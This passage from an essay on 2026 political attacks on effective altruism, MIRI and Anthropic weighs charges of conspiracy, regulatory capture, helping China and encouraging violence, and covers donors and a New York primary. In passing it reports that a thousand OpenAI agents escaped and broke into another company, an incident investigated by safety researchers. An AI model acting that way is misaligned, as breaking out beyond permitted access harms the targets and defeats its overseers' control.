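Officials mostly attacked effective altruism and Anthropic, while journalists and bloggers brought in the rationalists. The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, an explainer from the news agency AFP, traced the movement's interest in AI partly to the "neighboring movement" around Yudkowsky. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) ran under a photograph of Yudkowsky at a protest outside OpenAI. Talking Points Memo noted that Jacob Coxon, whose resignation had set off the alarm in Congress, spent his formative years among London rationalists. This coverage drew MIRI into the campaign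 against Anthropic, even though MIRI itself wants governments to stop the company.

### The charge of a coordinated network

The Stanford Review made the most detailed case that effective altruists had planned the whole sequence, from the employees' letter in July to Amodei's essay. Much of what it reports about people's jobs, grants, friendships and marriages is easy to check. What it infers from them is another matter:

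| What the Review reports | What it infers | A more ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders or funders of the two non-profits that helped with the employees' letter have ties to effective altruism | The letter was one step in a plan | People who fear AI fund and run groups that campaign about it |
| So do the METR and Redwood Research staff who investigated the Hugging Face attack | Their report prepared the ground for the resignation and the essay | Most people with the skills to investigate rogue agents work in AI safety |
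| The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his thread | A planned media run | He spoke to a reporter before he resigned in public |
| Two well-known safety advocates were among three accounts that reposted him within 15 minutes, although his account had no followers | The network was ready to promote him | Somebody told them to expect it, or they had read the Journal |
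| Ted Lieu introduced his bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure | He drafted it in response | The bill's text is dated eight days before the disclosure |

The evidence about Coxon is the strongest. He did plan how to announce his resignation, probably with some friends. But planning an announcement is much easier than arranging for a thousand of OpenAI's agents to break into another company, or for rival chief executives to endorse one another.

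Some of the other links are very weak. The Review repeatedly treats an account on the Effective Altruism Forum as a sign of membership, though anyone can open one. It connects Steven Adler, who helps to run one of the non-profits, to the movement through a former employer and a political donation. It leaves out that he used to work on safety at OpenAI, which more simply explains why he would help AI company employees with a letter.

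Personal ties are weak evidence of a conspiracy because a movement has them too. Suppose you start with a 10% suspicion that one group planned everything. Such a group would certainly have ties among its members. If a loose movement of like-minded people would have them 95% of the time, then discovering them should raise your suspicion to

0.10 × 1 / (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 10.5%

Other discoveries would raise it much further, such as messages from before July that set out the plan, donors who made grants conditional on repeating a message, or campaigners who privately disbelieved what they said in public. The Review reports none of these. The employees' letter openly named the two non-profits that had helped. People supposedly following one plan also spent the autumn attacking one another's proposals. Miotti dismissed Amodei's pacing proposal as useless for preventing extinction, and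 Samin told Anthropic's staff not to trust Amodei on politics.

Humans First, a campaign among Trump's supporters, is a harder case. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traced its origins to effective altruism and reported a claim that the wider movement had retained half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms "to provide them cover". More than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed the campaign's letter asking him to have the government approve the most powerful models before release. Nearly everyone who lobbies a Republican government hires Republicans to do it. But it would be deceptive if the organisers hid their own role from the signatories, and any campaign that relies on allies from the other side of politics should tell them who is organising it.

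The Harvard Salient's *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard*, another student investigation, objects that the Centre for Effective Altruism pays recent graduates to recruit undergraduates. Paid recruiters can put unfair pressure on eighteen-year-olds, as CFAR's workshops might have done. But the Salient quotes the centre's own job advertisement, so the centre was not keeping the recruiting secret.

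### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape regulation to serve their own interests, for instance by getting rules that only they can afford to follow. If compliance cost every AI developer $20 million a year, a company earning $20 billion would lose 0.1% of its revenue, and a start-up earning $20 million would lose all of it.

Vice President Vance had raised this suspicion well before 2026. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* says he suggested that AI companies that ask for regulation might want to crush future competitors. In September he compared the calls for a slowdown to a "Trojan horse", according to The Dossier, a newsletter fiercely opposed to the safety movement. The newsletter accused Amodei and Altman of building an "AI cartel" and wanting to keep others from following them.

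The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic would gain if regulators licensed a few trusted companies and kept everyone else out. But it fits some proposals less well, such as Lieu and Moran's bill, which would exempt most start-ups. Large companies also disagree about whether regulation would help them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk lobbied Trump against an industry-funded regulator and stalled it.

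Mowshowitz offered a different reply in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. If talk of extinction were a trick to attract helpful regulation, companies would encourage their staff to talk about it, but they discourage it, and the most worried employees keep resigning so that they can speak. This is good evidence that those employees mean what they say, but weaker evidence about their employers, since a company might want regulation and still prefer its executives to ask for it.

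The charge hardly fits MIRI, because its proposed treaty would end the business of making ever more powerful models. The treaty would still please the leading companies in one way, since they could keep selling their existing models while nobody could legally train a better one. But Anthropic hasn't sought a halt, and it would be very odd for it to do so when its investors are paying for future models.

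In a later article, The Dossier distinguished people who want a halt from companies that want to "pace" development. It argued that both groups want the right people in charge, and that those seeking a halt would settle for putting their friends in San Francisco in charge if they couldn't get one. That fallback is close to Scott Alexander's Plan C, which MIRI rejects. The Dossier accused the movement of wanting control but conceded that this wasn't a secret conspiracy, because the debate was happening in the open.

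### The charge of a world regulator that would help China

Sacks has described AI safety as a route to "Global AI Governance", which he called a power grab by "globalist institutions". The Dossier predicted a "U.N. for AI" and a "Paris Climate Deal 2.0" with China, which it said would amount to unilateral disarmament. Erwin's *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race*, from the previous December, compared effective altruists to people who wanted the West to destroy its own nuclear weapons and trust the Soviet Union.

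Part of this is true. MIRI does want an international body that can limit what American companies build. Altman has long favoured an AI regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that he and Amodei told the UN Security Council in September that no country or company could manage the risks alone.

"Unilateral disarmament" is an inaccurate description of MIRI's proposed treaty, which would bind China to the same limits. It is a fairer description of one country stopping alone, which Alexander attacked for much the same reason. The better objection to the treaty is that China might succeed in hiding data centres.

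How much this matters depends on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Giving up a lead over China would be an enormous sacrifice if the United States could build one that does what Americans want. MIRI believes nobody can, in which case the lead is worth nothing. Officials who call the danger a hoax have assumed, without arguing for it, that the United States could keep control, and the treaty's supporters have to persuade people that nobody could before the bargain looks attractive.

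### The charge of unelected people with odd beliefs

Critics on the left dislike the movement for nearly opposite reasons. Gyauch-Lewis argued that Silicon Valley's rich embraced effective altruism because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Futrelle mocked Trump's conspiracy theory but thought the movement's excesses were far worse than its fear of AI. Duncan's *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026) recounted the rationalists' history of abusive experiments and race science, and argued that this history matters because former members are now asking for the public's trust.

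Such critics also sometimes exaggerate. Gyges (2026), in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, says Yudkowsky is advising Bernie Sanders on AI policy. The evidence given is a video Sanders posted in March, in which he asked several experts whether AI might endanger humanity. That is a form of influence, but many people have had filmed conversations with senators.

An Economist editorial, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, made the fairest version of this charge. It called the administration's attacks too crude and credited effective altruists with predicting AI's rapid progress. But it warned that nobody can reliably do moral arithmetic about trillions of future people, and that those who try may stop caring about the rights of the people around them. Its strongest warning was about effective altruists in Silicon Valley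 who think only they can be trusted with powerful AI.

Peter Singer, the philosopher whose 1972 essay on famine inspired effective altruism, defended it in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*. He asked how a government that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could be against effectiveness. He also cited an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $2.6 billion given to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives, or about $7,600 per life. This answers the claim that effective altruists don't care about living people, but not the Economist's complaint about power over AI.

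A person's opinion about shrimp is irrelevant to whether OpenAI's agents escaped. Josh Marshall of Talking Points Memo, who finds the movement's ideas absurd, made the same point about AI's dangers. It is still reasonable to ask why so much of the expertise comes from one small social group. Until about 2023, few other people wanted to work on the problem. Legislators can reduce their dependence on this group by paying for independent experts. They can also ignore the group, as most of them did for years.

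The Economist's worry about trust applies strongly to the companies but less to MIRI, which wants governments to decide, although those governments would include China's.

### The money on both sides

The best-known donors on the safety side are Dustin Moskovitz, whose Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn. According to the Stanford Review, Coefficient Giving and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund are among Redwood Research's largest donors. The fund also supports Encode AI, one of the non-profits behind the employees' letter. Compact, a conservative magazine, counted $1.25 billion in 2025 spending by six grant-makers aligned with effective altruism. That is more than the sum Sacks complained about, but such grant-makers also fund malaria prevention and animal welfare, so the total doesn't show how much went to AI.

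Opponents of regulation have concentrated on elections. They work mainly through Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. In its filing for the first three months of 2026, Leading the Future (2026) reported receiving $25.2 million, spending $13.4 million and having $51.1 million left. Nearly all the spending went to affiliated groups, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

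By the end of March it had raised $75.5 million since its foundation. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that four people had given about 99% of the money. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna $12.5 million each. This is a clearer example of a few rich donors with a shared view than anything in the Stanford Review, so if that pattern were enough to prove a plot, it would prove one here.

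The two sides met in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district on 23 June 2026. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had sponsored New York's AI transparency law and wanted compulsory safety testing. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* sets out who paid for what:

| Spender | Who was behind it | Side | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Technology investors and executives | Against Bores | Over $8 million |
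| Jobs and Democracy PAC | The Public First network, which Anthropic funds indirectly | For Bores | Over $13 million |
| You Can Push Back | The cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC | AI workers and people with links to effective altruism and AI safety | For Bores | $2.5 million |
| Michael Bloomberg | Himself | For Micah Lasher, his main rival | At least $10 million |

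Lasher won by about four percentage points. The safety side had spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future, so industry money alone does not explain Bores's defeat. But Bores had always been the underdog. His odds on the prediction market Kalshi were 10% when Leading the Future entered the race in November and 31% the day before the vote. The attacks on him also brought a lot of friendly press coverage. Leading the Future ran advertisements attacking him for having worked at Palantir, although one of the group's donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded that company. Lasher disowned both sides' money in his victory speech.

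It's also unclear how much of the pro-Bores advertising Anthropic paid for, because Transformer reported separately that the company's donations can't go towards influencing elections. The Stanford Review says Anthropic was the second-largest contributor to Lieu's campaign committee and the largest to that of Jay Obernolte, a Republican who introduced another AI bill. American companies can't give directly to candidates, so such rankings normally count donations from employees and company committees. Politicians should still disclose these gifts whenever they write rules for the donor. As a charity, MIRI is forbidden by American law to back candidates.

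### The charge of encouraging violence

On 10 April 2026 someone threw an incendiary device at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. When police arrested the suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, at OpenAI's headquarters, he was carrying a list of AI leaders to kill and a description of AI's threat to humanity, according to *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026). Two days later someone reportedly fired a gun at the same house. Nobody was hurt.

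The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* argued that such attacks follow from what the movement teaches. It asked how someone who judges actions by their results can rule out violence if AI is going to kill everyone and peaceful methods fail. PauseAI, whose public chat server the first suspect had joined, said violence was "antithetical to everything we stand for", and Stop AI also condemned the attack. The article accepted that both groups were sincere but said that no prominent figure had answered its question.

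Yudkowsky had answered it three years earlier, when he defended his TIME article by saying that individual attacks would be wrong and wouldn't stop AI. The second claim is easy to defend, because OpenAI would replace a dead chief executive within days, while politicians would become much less willing to listen to anyone who shared the killer's fears. The invented figures used earlier put the chance of survival at 70% with a global pause and 40% without one. On those figures, lowering the chance of a pause by one percentage point lowers the chance of survival by 0.3 points, which amounts to 24 million expected deaths.

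But a person who is frightened enough can convince himself that his own attack would be the exception, so Yudkowsky's 2008 warning about arguments for breaking moral rules matters more.

Talk of extinction may make violence more likely. Moreno-Gama's papers suggest that it influenced him, and among many millions of listeners it would be surprising if it never influenced anyone. But attackers have had other motives. Four days before the first attack on Altman's house, a man fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Abrams also describes a foiled plot to attack an event at the White House with explosive drones. One suspect had been in contact with a group that worried, among other things, about data centres using up local water. Neither case has a reported connection to fears about superintelligence.

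People who sincerely believe in a danger can't reasonably be expected to keep quiet about it because a stranger might react violently, but they can say plainly and often that violence is wrong. MIRI has a particular reason to do so, since its best-known proposal includes air strikes and a careless reader may miss that only governments are meant to carry them out.

### Whether the attacks worked

The attacks don't seem to have made Americans less afraid of AI. Nolan and Forlini thought hostility to AI had grown. They cite a Politico poll, taken after the attacks began, in which 63% said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. In David Shor's September polling, large majorities of voters in both parties supported immediate government action, even when the question mentioned the risk from China.

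These polls can't show what the attacks achieved, because Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and the Pentagon's posts all reached the public within about a week. Concern might have risen even faster without the posts. Researchers could measure the posts' effect by showing them to some randomly chosen people and not to others, as Hoes and Gilardi did with headlines about catastrophe. Asking about effective altruism by name would also help, because people can despise the movement and still fear AI.

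Effective altruists were fairly cheerful. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that "people are curious to learn about us now" and that the movement was growing again after the damage from FTX (Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026)). He also admitted that its ideas were strange enough to be misunderstood.

The two White House briefs were for a much smaller audience and were meant to turn Trump against Amodei. They apparently failed, since Anthropic signed the White House Accord with Trump two days after the dinner. But the Accord is voluntary, which is close to the light-touch approach Sacks had been recommending.
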